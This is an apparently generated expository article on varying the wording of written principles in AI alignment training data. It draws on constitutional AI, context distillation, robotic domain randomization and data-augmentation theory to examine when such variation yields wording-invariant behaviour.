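# Randomizing the wording of principles to make trained values robust

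## Where does the wording of a principle enter training?

Randomizing the wording of principles is a way of producing training data for large language models. A developer who wants a model to have some attribute, such as honesty, states it in a sentence or short passage, called the principle, and has a model write training examples guided by that text. The developer can use one wording throughout or randomly draw a new one for each example from a set of phrasings, called the wording pool. The random draw is meant to instil the attribute itself instead of a habit that depends on one sentence. Whether it can do so depends partly on which model is given the wording and at what stage, and existing methods differ on this.

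### Training a model from written text

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that response.

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the user's first message, usually to set a role, a tone or some rules. It affects the model's output only while it remains in the input, and it doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

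Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, their choices train a preference model that scores responses, and the assistant then learns by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. The labels are the expensive part. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that this training usually uses tens of thousands of labels or more, and that nobody can feasibly summarize their combined effect on a model. A short list of principles is easier to read and quicker to change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that an edited principle spreads through the system quickly, while a new policy for human annotators requires teaching them the policy and having them label many outputs again.

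Training a model on written principles makes the result depend heavily on a few sentences. A document that collects these principles is called a constitution or spec. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to compose and check constitutions, describes the effect of a principle's framing on the finished model as hard to know, because testing it requires training a separate model for each version.

### Critique and revision

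Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that people or models had written to draw out bad behaviour, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answered, the researchers appended a critique request, which asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer. Once it had written the critique, they appended a revision request, which asked for a new answer with the harm removed. Each principle was a pair of these requests. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them "quite similar" and others aimed at narrower matters such as gender bias or suitability for children, and drew one at random for every revision. Each of 182,831 requests went through four rounds, for a total of about 730,000 revisions.

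For fine-tuning, the researchers joined the original request to the revised answer and left out everything in between. The principle was in the input of the generator, the model that writes the training data, but never in the input of the model being trained. A wording that appears only in the generator's input is called a hidden wording.

The revisions' harmlessness scores stayed roughly level as the number of principles in the random draw grew. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set to give more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not study this quantitatively. Their principles differed in content as well as phrasing, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of wording.

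### Sampling with a prompt, then deleting it

A more direct method puts the principle in a prompt, collects what the model produces, and trains a model to produce the same without the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced it as context distillation. Their prompt held 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. They trained the model to minimize

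L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and pθ the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they agree. Lowering it makes the new model predict text without C as the old one did with C. This differs from fine-tuning on C itself. A model that has the numbers 1 to 63 in its input expects 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list does not immediately expect 64. Little went missing in the distillation: contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

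*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the arrangement as a teacher and a student that start as the same model and differ only in what they receive and predict. Many developers use a simpler version, in which they sample whole responses with the prompt, delete the prompt, and fine-tune on the responses. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did this for safety with prompts such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and that it filled templates with different adjectives, such as "respectful" and "wise". These prompts were an early wording pool, although the adjectives are hardly synonyms. When the model's original answer was already good, the prompted answer tended to be vaguer and to dwell on generic concerns, so Meta kept a prompted answer only when its safety scoring model rated it above the original.

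Later variants change what the student learns from:

- In deliberative alignment, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, the generator reasons about written safety policies before it answers. The developer then discards the policies and keeps the request, the reasoning and the response. Reasoning of this kind can carry phrases from the policy into the training example.
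- Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave a teacher model a constitution in its system prompt and used its answers as the preferred half of each comparison. The student's own answers, written without the constitution, were the rejected half.
- Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the response without the prompt and had a teacher with the prompt supply target probabilities for each token. On medical questions, a small Llama model scored 59.4% unaided, 66.4% with the prompt in its input and 76.3% after distillation with the prompt gone. Training and test questions came from the same collection, so some of the gain may be familiarity with that kind of question.

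A hidden wording can still matter a great deal, because it determines how the teacher behaves. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 30 safety prompts for a teacher and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Among the prompts they tried in training, that rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and students whose teachers had the more effective prompts were less harmful after training. They therefore picked the best prompt instead of drawing one at random. Their prompts varied in strength, length and specificity, so rephrasing alone would probably produce a smaller spread.

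### Giving the principle to a model that ranks answers

The other half of Constitutional AI applies principles to preference training. A feedback model receives a conversation, two answers marked A and B, and a principle phrased as a question about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as labels, trained a preference model on these labels and human judgements of helpfulness, and then trained the assistant on the preference model's scores. They again wrote 16 principles and drew one for each comparison.

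Here the wording affects the assistant less directly than in the earlier methods, because the assistant writes its own answers and receives scores for them instead of learning from text that someone wrote under the principle. Bai and colleagues judged qualitatively that the preference model was notably more robust with 16 principles than with one, but they gave no figure.

Independent evidence suggests that models used as judges are sensitive to phrasing. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model labelled work tasks by their exposure to automation. The researchers repeated the labelling for 1,000 tasks with three rewordings of the instructions that kept every threshold and rule. The yes-or-no label matched the original for 84% to 89% of tasks. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels of the scale, which suggests that rewording mainly moves borderline cases. Such cases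 are common when a judge compares two decent answers to the same question.

### Synthetic documents

Developers can also train a model on generated articles, stories and reports that discuss or illustrate the principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places this stage between pre-training and fine-tuning on conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompts for one such pipeline at Anthropic, in which Claude produces documents, conversations, responses and rankings from its constitution. Claude lists about a hundred kinds of document, divides them into several thousand subtypes, and drafts texts for each subtype with the whole constitution in its input. A fresh instance of Claude then rewrites every draft.

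Under the drafting prompt, documents should quote the constitution directly where that would be natural, as in a blog post about it, but science fiction should not mention it at all. The blog posts therefore include the constitution's own sentences, while the stories show only conduct. A phrasing that stays in the training example, as in the blog posts, is a visible wording. Many documents will also restate a principle in words that no developer chose. Maiya and colleagues produced such restatements on purpose by asking their partly trained models to write at length about their own character, 10,000 times for each model and persona, and training on the results.

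### One principle, five wordings

Honesty shows how far phrasings of one principle can spread. All of these come from published work or from models in use:

- "AI should be honest"
- "AI should not deceive users", which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) pairs with the wording above
- "please don't share false information", from the default system prompt of Llama 2, as *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reprints it
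- "The assistant gives helpful and honest answers", from the default prompt of the MPT chat models, which appears in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024)
- "You are deeply committed to honesty and strongly opposed to deception in all forms", one of the prompts that Kutasov and colleagues used for sampling and then removed

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* treats the first pair as logically equivalent but warns that people may agree with them at different rates. Even the equivalence is open to question, because Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of honesty. An assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and an overconfident one can fail that standard without intending to deceive. The Llama 2 wording is narrower still, since it applies to questions whose answer the model does not know. A pool of these five wordings would therefore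 contain some drift (unintended changes in meaning or strength caused by rephrasing).

Suppose a user asks whether a bakery's business plan is ready to show the bank, and the plan assumes 400 customers a day in a village of 900 people. The generator receives the question together with the "deeply committed to honesty" prompt, and replies that the customer figure is not believable and that the bank will notice. The wording is visible in the training example if the developer saves the prompt along with the question and reply, and hidden if the developer deletes the prompt first.

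Let w be the wording of the principle, x the request and y the response. The generator always writes y from w and x, but training raises pθ(y | x) if the wording is hidden from the trained model and pθ(y | w, x) if it is visible. If the wording is hidden, the model cannot learn to associate the behaviour with w, and a pool of wordings affects it only through the responses, which become a blend of what the generator writes under each phrasing. If the wording is visible, the model can learn to associate it with the behaviour, and may then show the behaviour mainly when such wording is present. This effect is known as conditionalization.

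Deleting a prompt from a training example does not always remove its wording, because the response may repeat it. The most effective of the prompts that Kutasov and colleagues deleted describes a model that is "deeply opposed to deception" and puts great weight on operating transparently within established rules. In a response they sampled with that prompt, the model lists among its obligations that it is "explicitly opposed to deception" and must operate transparently within established rules. Much of the prompt's phrasing therefore stayed in the training example, where the model could learn it.

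### Invariance, and what else can vary

A model is invariant to wording if its behaviour stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Strictly, this requires pθ(y | w, x) = pθ(y | w′, x) for every request x and every two wordings w and w′ with the same meaning. A practical test only checks that the attribute appears about equally often under both wordings. If no principle is present at test time, the test compares two models, one trained on data from w and the other on data from w′. An invariant model can still lack the attribute, since a model that lied under all five honesty wordings would be invariant.

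The wording of the principle, the user's request and the situation may all differ between training and use. The bakery owner might ask whether the plan is ready, or whether a bank would lend on it. Tests that reword requests need careful checking. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 questions under instructions to keep every fact and option, two other models checked each rewrite for meaning, constraints, natural English and a real change of wording, and about one in twelve failed. The situation would differ if, for example, the model were keeping the bakery's accounts on its own and found a mistake it had made last month that nobody had asked about.

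Success with one of these does not imply success with another. Askell and colleagues found that paraphrasing test questions rarely confused their large models, and stopped using the paraphrases. But on a standard word-prediction test, the format of the question changed accuracy much more than their alignment prompt did. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model reported different beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They also trained a model on ethical dilemmas built like those in their test, which reduced misconduct on that test but not in a separate set of audits. None of these comparisons reworded a principle, so they do not test invariance to its wording.

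## How does randomizing a feature teach a model to ignore it?

Robotics researchers met a similar problem before language-model developers did. Training on a physical robot is slow and can damage it, so they train models in simulators, where training is faster and failures are harmless. But no simulator matches the world exactly, and a model can come to rely on a detail of the simulation that the real world lacks. One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is domain randomization, which randomly varies the irrelevant features of the simulation so that relying on any one value of them no longer helps the model.

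The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace it to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a robot's simulated sensors and motors while its controller was learning. In the notation of the review, ordinary training maximizes a score J(θ, ξ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and ξ for the simulator's settings, such as friction or colour. Domain randomization maximizes the average score over settings drawn from a distribution p:

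J(θ) = E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of J(θ, ξ)

For a wording pool, ξ would be the wording of the principle and p the random draw from the pool.

### Random textures on a simulated table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularized the method with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained one neural network for each of eight geometric shapes to locate a target object of that shape on a table from a single camera image. All the training images for this task came from a simulator. For each image, the simulator chose a random texture for every surface (a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern) and varied the camera, the lights, the target's position and the number of other objects on the table. The scenes looked nothing like a real room. The target's colour was also random, so only its shape and size could identify it.

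The researchers then tested the networks on 480 real photographs, some of which showed the target among other objects or partly hidden. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so the networks still depended somewhat on the simulation. A robot using two of the detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Most of the networks started from weights pre-trained on ordinary photographs, but with enough simulated data, networks trained from scratch did nearly as well.

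To find out how much variety was needed, Tobin and colleagues kept the number of training images at 10,000 and changed the number of distinct texture and lighting schemes. Accuracy on real photographs fell substantially with fewer than 1,000 schemes. With 1,000 schemes, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000 images, so extra object positions added little until the textures varied more.

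The benefit was also specific to the varied feature. Leaving other objects out of the training scenes raised the error on cluttered photographs from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but raised the error on photographs of the target alone only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm.

A network trained without randomization can perform well in simulation and still fail on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a vision network to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomization, its average error was 4° on simulated images but 129° on real ones, and the latter is roughly what random guessing would give. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

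A model can still rely on a cue that stays constant in training. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) randomized background textures and surrounding objects but kept the target's colour within 10% of its real colour. Their model found targets against new backgrounds but missed the target when another object of the same colour was in view. Detectors that Tobin and colleagues trained with fully random colours could tell objects of the same colour apart. The two projects differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if Alghonaim and Johns's model had learned to search for the target's colour.

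### A toy model of cue weights

Simple arithmetic shows why variety can shift a model's reliance from a cue to something more general. Suppose that K wordings appear in the training prompts, and that the strength of the attribute in a response is a + b_k when wording k is present. The general weight a acts in every response, and the cue weight b_k acts only under wording k. Training demands full strength under every wording:

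a + b_k = 1 for k = 1, …, K

Many choices of weights satisfy this. Let the learner pick the smallest, meaning the choice that minimizes a² + b₁² + … + b_K². Each b_k must equal 1 − a, so the quantity to minimize is a² + K(1 − a)². Setting its derivative to zero gives a = K(1 − a), and therefore

a = K / (K + 1)

If the developer removes the prompt, only the general weight, a, remains. Training with one wording leaves 0.50 of the trait, ten wordings leave 0.91, and a hundred leave 0.99. More of the trait remains as K grows because the general weight contributes to it under all K wordings, whereas each cue weight contributes under only one.

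Now add a cue that all the wordings share. They might all sit in a system prompt, for example, or all be English sentences addressed to an assistant. Give this cue a weight c, so that training demands a + c + b_k = 1. The weights a and c act in exactly the same training examples, so the learner treats them alike, and the smallest solution is

a = c = K / (2K + 1)

The value of *a* never exceeds 0.5, however many wordings the pool contains. Testing with a wording kept out of training would not reveal the problem. The new wording has no cue weight of its own, but it still contains the shared cue, so the trait appears at strength *a* + *c*.

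| Wordings in the pool | No prompt at test time, no shared cue in training | No prompt at test time, shared cue in training | Held-out wording at test time, shared cue in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

With ten wordings, a developer could therefore measure 95% of the trait under a new phrasing and still lose half of it after deleting the system prompt. Adding training examples with no system prompt would fix this because they directly require a = 1, whereas adding more phrasings would not.

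This is only an illustration. A real network has no separate weight for each sentence, and it begins with whatever pre-training taught it about paraphrase. The numbers also depend on what "smallest" means. Without a shared cue, a learner that minimized the sum of the absolute weights would put everything into *a* as soon as there were two wordings. The table also doesn't show how many wordings a real network would need. Ten nearly suffice in the toy model, but the detectors of Tobin and colleagues needed about a thousand textures. Finally, the arithmetic applies only to visible wordings.

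### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained this way is guaranteed to work in the real world. They model the simulator as a set U of M Markov decision processes. Each process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The processes differ only in those probabilities. The simulator draws one process at random at the start of each episode. This setup is called a latent Markov decision process because the learner is not told which process was drawn.

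The theory assumes that training finds the policy with the best average score over U. It also assumes that the real environment, M*, is one of the members of U. The quantity to bound is the gap between the best possible score in the real environment and the score that the trained policy π earns there:

Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*)

Over an episode of H steps, the gap could be as large as H. Chen and colleagues prove much smaller bounds, provided that a policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average:

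- If every two members of U differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of log H.
- If some members are nearly alike, the gap is at most of order D√(M³H log(MH)). The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long episodes.
- For any policy, there are sets of M environments on which the gap is at least of order √(DMH), so growth with the square root of H is unavoidable in general.
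- If U is infinite, as when friction can take any value in a range, the proof needs the draw to land near the real environment often enough, and the policy's score to change smoothly there. Without such a condition the gap can be of order H.

To prove this, the researchers first construct a policy whose gap is at most C in every environment in U. When the environments differ clearly, this policy tries informative actions, works out which environment it is in, and then acts optimally for it. They then compare this policy with the one that domain randomization finds, which has the best average, so its gaps across the M environments add up to at most MC. No gap is negative, so none can exceed MC.

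The construction needs memory because a policy that responds only to the current state can't accumulate evidence about which environment it is in. Chen and colleagues conclude that without memory the worst-case loss must grow in proportion to H. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, the known bounds also need a finite set of actions, while most robots have a continuous range.

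For wording, the most important assumption is that M* belongs to U, which corresponds to assuming that the phrasings that occur in use resemble some in the pool. The theorems give no guarantee for phrasings unlike any in the pool. The bounds also grow with M, the size of the pool. A larger pool is more likely to cover the phrasings that occur in use, but each phrasing then contributes less to the average that training maximizes, and the guarantee for any single one weakens.

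### Ignoring a difference or identifying it

Randomization can teach a policy to ignore the differences between environments, or to detect which environment it is in and adapt. Good average performance does not show which of these the policy has learned.

OpenAI's robot hand learned to adapt to the physics of each simulation. Akkaya and colleagues gave its policy a memory and trained it in simulations with varying friction, gravity, cube size and other physical properties. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slower again, although the physics had not changed.

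OpenAI also trained a small classifier to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After 4.8 seconds of handling, the classifier was right 68% of the time for the policy trained on the narrowest ranges and 83% for the one trained on the widest. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which may account for part of the increase. But the policy trained on the most variation in size was also the one whose memory held the most information about size. OpenAI explained the transfer to the real hand by saying that the network learns to identify its physical surroundings quickly and adjust to them.

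The hand and the table-top detectors differ because their tasks differ. A larger cube calls for different finger movements, so information about size improves the policy's score, whereas a cube's colour doesn't help a detector locate it. The classifier results fit this explanation, since accuracy was much lower for the cube's mass (50% to 60%), which probably matters less for turning it. Training rewards a model for identifying a feature only when the best response depends on that feature, although the model may still register other features internally.

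Sometimes it helps a model to tell its training sources apart. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the best policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data can distinguish the two, and a modest visual difference between them improves results. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect the best policy to treat both alike.

The same reasoning applies to visible wordings. If the generator answers the bakery owner equally frankly under all five honesty wordings, the trained model gains nothing by using the wording to predict the response. But if the generator is blunt under "deeply committed to honesty" and gentler under "please don't share false information", the wording helps predict the response, and a model that distinguishes the two will have the lowest training loss. A larger pool would not prevent this, because it would supply more examples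 of the same association. Unlike the robot hand, the model would not need to infer anything over time, because the wording is in its input.

A developer who wants a model to ignore wording therefore has to check the responses as well as the pool of wordings. If a reader could guess from a response which wording was used, training on that data teaches the model to respond differently depending on the wording.

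### How wide should the range be?

Wider ranges cover more of the real world but make training harder. Muratore and colleagues note that randomization is pointless with too little noise and that learning fails with too much. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that, between these extremes, a policy may settle on actions that are safe across the whole range and so behave too cautiously on the actual robot.

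Randomizing a feature too widely can reduce performance only moderately. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared narrow, medium and wide randomization ranges for a walking robot. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed.

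Randomizing too widely from the start can prevent a model from learning the task at all. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to a target, varying 17 physical properties. Policies trained without randomization succeeded in 13% of 30 real attempts. Policies trained from the start on the full range succeeded in none, and they almost never succeeded in simulation either.

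Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues introduced, starts from a single simulated environment and widens the range of each randomized property as the model improves. The algorithm repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and measures performance. It moves that edge outwards if average performance is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one.

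OpenAI tested this on the real hand by counting how many times in a row it could turn a block to a requested position, up to 50. After about 14 days of training, a policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 and one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The policy with the widest ranges averaged 32.0, but it had also trained for much longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to width alone. Each of these averages comes from ten trials. An earlier policy with narrow, hand-chosen ranges had averaged 18.8, but it averaged only 4.0 after OpenAI changed its robot and simulator.

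Widening the randomization ranges gradually seems to speed up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, training took longer as the ranges got wider, and all of these policies learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew.

Tiboni and colleagues turned the trade-off into an explicit optimization problem:

maximize H(ν) subject to G(θ, ν) ≥ α

Here ν is the distribution of simulator settings, and its entropy H(ν) measures how spread out it is. G is the share of attempts that succeed under ν, and α is the lowest share the developer will accept, which the researchers set at one half. The method spreads the settings as widely as it can while keeping G at or above α. On the box-pushing task, it succeeded 60% of the time with the real arm, compared with 27% for automatic domain randomization, which the researchers thought used its data less efficiently. A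 developer could build a pool of wordings the same way, starting with close paraphrases and adding more distant ones as long as the trained model still showed the attribute often enough.

Offline domain randomization uses recordings from the real system to choose the range of simulator settings. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that chooses the distribution of settings under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. They prove that with enough data the distribution concentrates on the true settings, if some setting matches the real system and the recordings contain enough information to tell settings apart. If no setting matches, the distribution converges to the best approximation the simulator allows. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a related method that keeps adjusting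 the distribution until simulated movements match real ones.

The counterpart for wording would be to collect the phrasings that businesses and users actually write and draw the pool from those. The theorem would not carry over unchanged. It makes sense for a robot's distribution to shrink towards a point because the robot has one true set of physical properties, but a deployed assistant receives many phrasings, so a pool fitted to them ought to stay broad.

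How often the settings change can matter too. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot models that take images and written instructions. Changing the background in every frame instead of once per episode raised real-world success by up to about 13%. This gives some support to drawing a new wording for each training example instead of each batch, though the evidence comes from images.

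### From textures to wordings

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language models that use software tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, unpredictable motors with temporary software errors, and clutter on the table with irrelevant tools. These substitutions work because the correct action usually stays the same when a message contains a typo.

The analogy is closest when the model can see the wording and all the paraphrases have the same meaning and lead to the same responses. The wording is then part of the model's input, as texture is part of an image, and doesn't affect the right answer. In that case, the robotics results suggest that varying the wording should make the model depend less on any one phrasing, but won't remove its dependence on features all the phrasings share. They also suggest that a pool of phrasings can be too diverse for the model to learn from.

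The analogy is weaker when the wording is hidden from the trained model, because the feature that varies is missing from the model's input. This is more like having many people label the same photographs, each with slightly different guidance. The labels may become more varied or less idiosyncratic, but the trained model gets no practice at ignoring the guidance.

The width of a range is also harder to define for wording than for friction. Friction has a numerical scale, so an algorithm can move the edge of its range by a small step. Sentences have no such scale, and counting the words they share doesn't provide one. Adding "knowingly" to "never deceive users" changes the meaning, yet a paraphrase can replace every word of a sentence and still mean the same thing.

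The most serious difference is that rephrasing a principle can change its meaning, and therefore the training target. Changing the textures in a simulator doesn't move the object, so the label for its position stays correct however strange the scene looks. But "AI should be honest" covers calibration, for example, while "AI should not deceive users" may not. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that inconsistent combinations of settings can teach a robot the wrong invariances. Training on those two sentences as though they were paraphrases could likewise teach a model to ignore calibration as a mere difference in wording.

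## What does the mathematics of data augmentation promise?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to a dataset, each labeled with the original's correct answer. Developers of image classifiers commonly train on cropped and flipped photographs, since flipping a photograph of a cat doesn't change its correct label. Randomizing the wording of a principle in each example applies the same idea to text, provided the new wording doesn't change the right response. Statisticians have worked out the benefits of augmentation when this condition holds exactly and the drawbacks when it holds only approximately.

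### Orbits and averages

Let g be a transformation of an input x, and let f*(x) be the correct answer. The transformation leaves the answer unchanged if f*(gx) = f*(x) for every x. Whether this holds depends on the task. A shoe turned upside down is still a shoe, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. For this reason, Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, removed the 9s from their data before training a classifier on rotated digits.

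Most of the theory assumes that the transformations form a group. One member of a group does nothing, any two members applied in a row amount to a third, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The four rotations by multiples of 90° are an example. The orbit of x is the set of all versions of x that the group can produce, so a photograph has four versions in its orbit under these rotations. For any function f, such as a model's score for an input, the orbit average is

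f̄(x) = average over g in G of f(gx)

This average is the same for every member of an orbit, because each member leads to the same set of versions.

When the wording is visible, the input is a pair (w, x), where w is the wording and x is the request. A developer can number the wordings in a pool from 1 to K and define each transformation as a shift by a fixed number of places along the list, wrapping from K back to 1. These shifts form a group, and the orbit of the bakery question is the set of inputs that pair it with each wording in the pool. The shifts only move between wordings in the pool, so no orbit includes a wording from outside it.

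### What averaging gains

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, first assume exact invariance, which means that the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data. For training examples this covers the response as well as the input, so a given response must be just as likely under one wording as under another. They prove that f̄ then has the same mean as f, and that

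Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + average over X of Var_g f(gX)

The first term on the right is the variation between orbits, and the second is the variation within them, which averaging removes. Suppose a measure of frankness gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the bakery question under two wordings, and 0.2 and 0.4 for a question about a friend's poem. The variance of the four scores is 0.05. The averages for the two questions are 0.7 and 0.3, which have a variance of 0.04, and the remaining 0.01 is the variance within each question.

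If f is an estimate computed from data, averaging it over the orbit leaves its bias (its systematic error) unchanged and never raises its variance, so its expected squared error falls or stays the same. The reduction can be large. In a linear regression example from Chen, Dobriban and Lee, where the order of the p inputs doesn't matter, averaging over all orderings divides the error by p.

Training estimates the average by applying a random transformation to each example at each step and using the resulting gradient of the loss to adjust the parameters. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that, on average, this gradient equals the gradient of the loss averaged over orbits. The gain depends on how much the gradients differ within an orbit. If a model already responds to every wording in the same way, averaging over wordings doesn't help. Pre-training teaches language models a great deal about paraphrase,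 so the gain may be smaller for them than for a network trained from scratch.

When invariance is only approximate, averaging still removes variance but can add bias. Chen, Dobriban and Lee measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Let W be this distance between estimates from the original data and from the transformed data, averaged over transformations. The change in mean squared error then lies within

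−V ± W(W + 2B + 4M)

where V is the variance within orbits, B the size of the original estimate's bias and M the largest value the estimate can take. Averaging certainly helps if V exceeds the second term, and otherwise it may do harm.

As the number of examples n grows, variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but any difference between the parameters that minimize the augmented loss and those that minimize the original loss remains. The same slightly inaccurate pool of wordings could therefore improve a model trained on a few hundred examples and worsen one trained on a million.

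The added bias may be small in practice. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) analyses a simple model fitted to randomly chosen features of the input. At the augmentation strengths practitioners use, variance fell while bias hardly changed, and bias rose markedly only under unrealistically strong augmentation. The paper attributes the small change in bias to the bias the model already had, because its features did not match the true function. The result is less reassuring for drift, which alters the responses as well as the input.

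### Trained and built-in invariance

A model trained on augmented data need not be invariant. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, compare augmentation with feature averaging, which runs the model on every transformed version of an input and averages the results. For an input x with correct answer y, the two methods minimize different quantities:

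- Augmentation: average over g of loss(f(gx), y)
- Feature averaging: loss(average over g of f(gx), y)

Feature averaging makes the output invariant because every member of an orbit has the same average. Augmentation only penalizes errors, so a model can keep its average error low while its outputs still differ between wordings. If the right frankness score is 0.7 and a model produces 0.6 under one wording and 0.8 under another, the average squared loss is only 0.01. Averaging the two outputs first gives 0.7 and a loss of zero. For any convex loss, such as squared error, the averaged model does at least as well as the original.

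The distinction between augmentation and built-in invariance disappears in simple cases. Lyle and colleagues prove that when a linear model has a strictly convex loss, the best fit to fully augmented data is invariant. Duan and Montúfar extend this to networks with several linear layers and a squared-error loss, where full augmentation and built-in invariance lead to the same optimum. When they trained such a network on 1,000 digits in four orientations, the part of its weights that depended on orientation first grew and then shrank towards zero. Duan and Montúfar add that the equivalence generally fails for more complicated models or other losses. Language models are non-linear and usually train on a loss other than squared error, so these proofs don't cover them.

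An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained with full augmentation is exactly invariant, even on inputs unlike the training data, although the individual networks are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to finite-width networks and randomly sampled transformations, if the distribution of starting weights has the right symmetry. These proofs do not cover fine-tuning one language model from one pre-trained starting point, because they require an ensemble with random starting weights.

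A developer could make a model invariant to wording by running it once under each of the K wordings in the pool and averaging its next-token probabilities. This would take K times as much compute, and the developer would have to replace any incoming phrasing with the whole pool. Converting every incoming phrasing to one standard text would take less compute, but the converter would have to recognize paraphrases correctly.

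Averaging during training can also make a network depend on it. When Lyle and colleagues trained an image network with feature averaging over a few random rotations, its loss without averaging rose as training went on. They recommend averaging a model's outputs when it is in use, even if it was trained with ordinary augmentation.

### Why invariance may not extend to new cases

The augmented loss depends only on a model's outputs for the training examples and their sampled transformations, so two models that agree on these outputs have the same loss even if they differ on other inputs. Whether invariance extends beyond the sampled inputs depends on what else the model has learned and how it represents its input.

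Lyle and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in four orientations, then measured how much its predictions varied when they rotated other images. The predictions varied little for new digits. The variation for pictures of clothing grew during training, even as the variation for digits fell. The network had learned to handle rotated digits but had not learned to ignore rotation in general.

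Even within one dataset, a network may not extend invariance from one class to another. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on nine digits in eight orientations and on the tenth in every orientation except upright. Three kinds of network recognized new examples in familiar orientations well but did considerably worse on the upright tenth digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but adding more intermediate angles did. Perin and Deny also analyzed very wide networks and found that success requires that classes be clearly distinct and that the members of each orbit lie close together.

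Other experiments with images differ on how far learned invariance reaches:

- *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that augmentation made networks less sensitive to shifts mainly in images prepared the same way as the training images.
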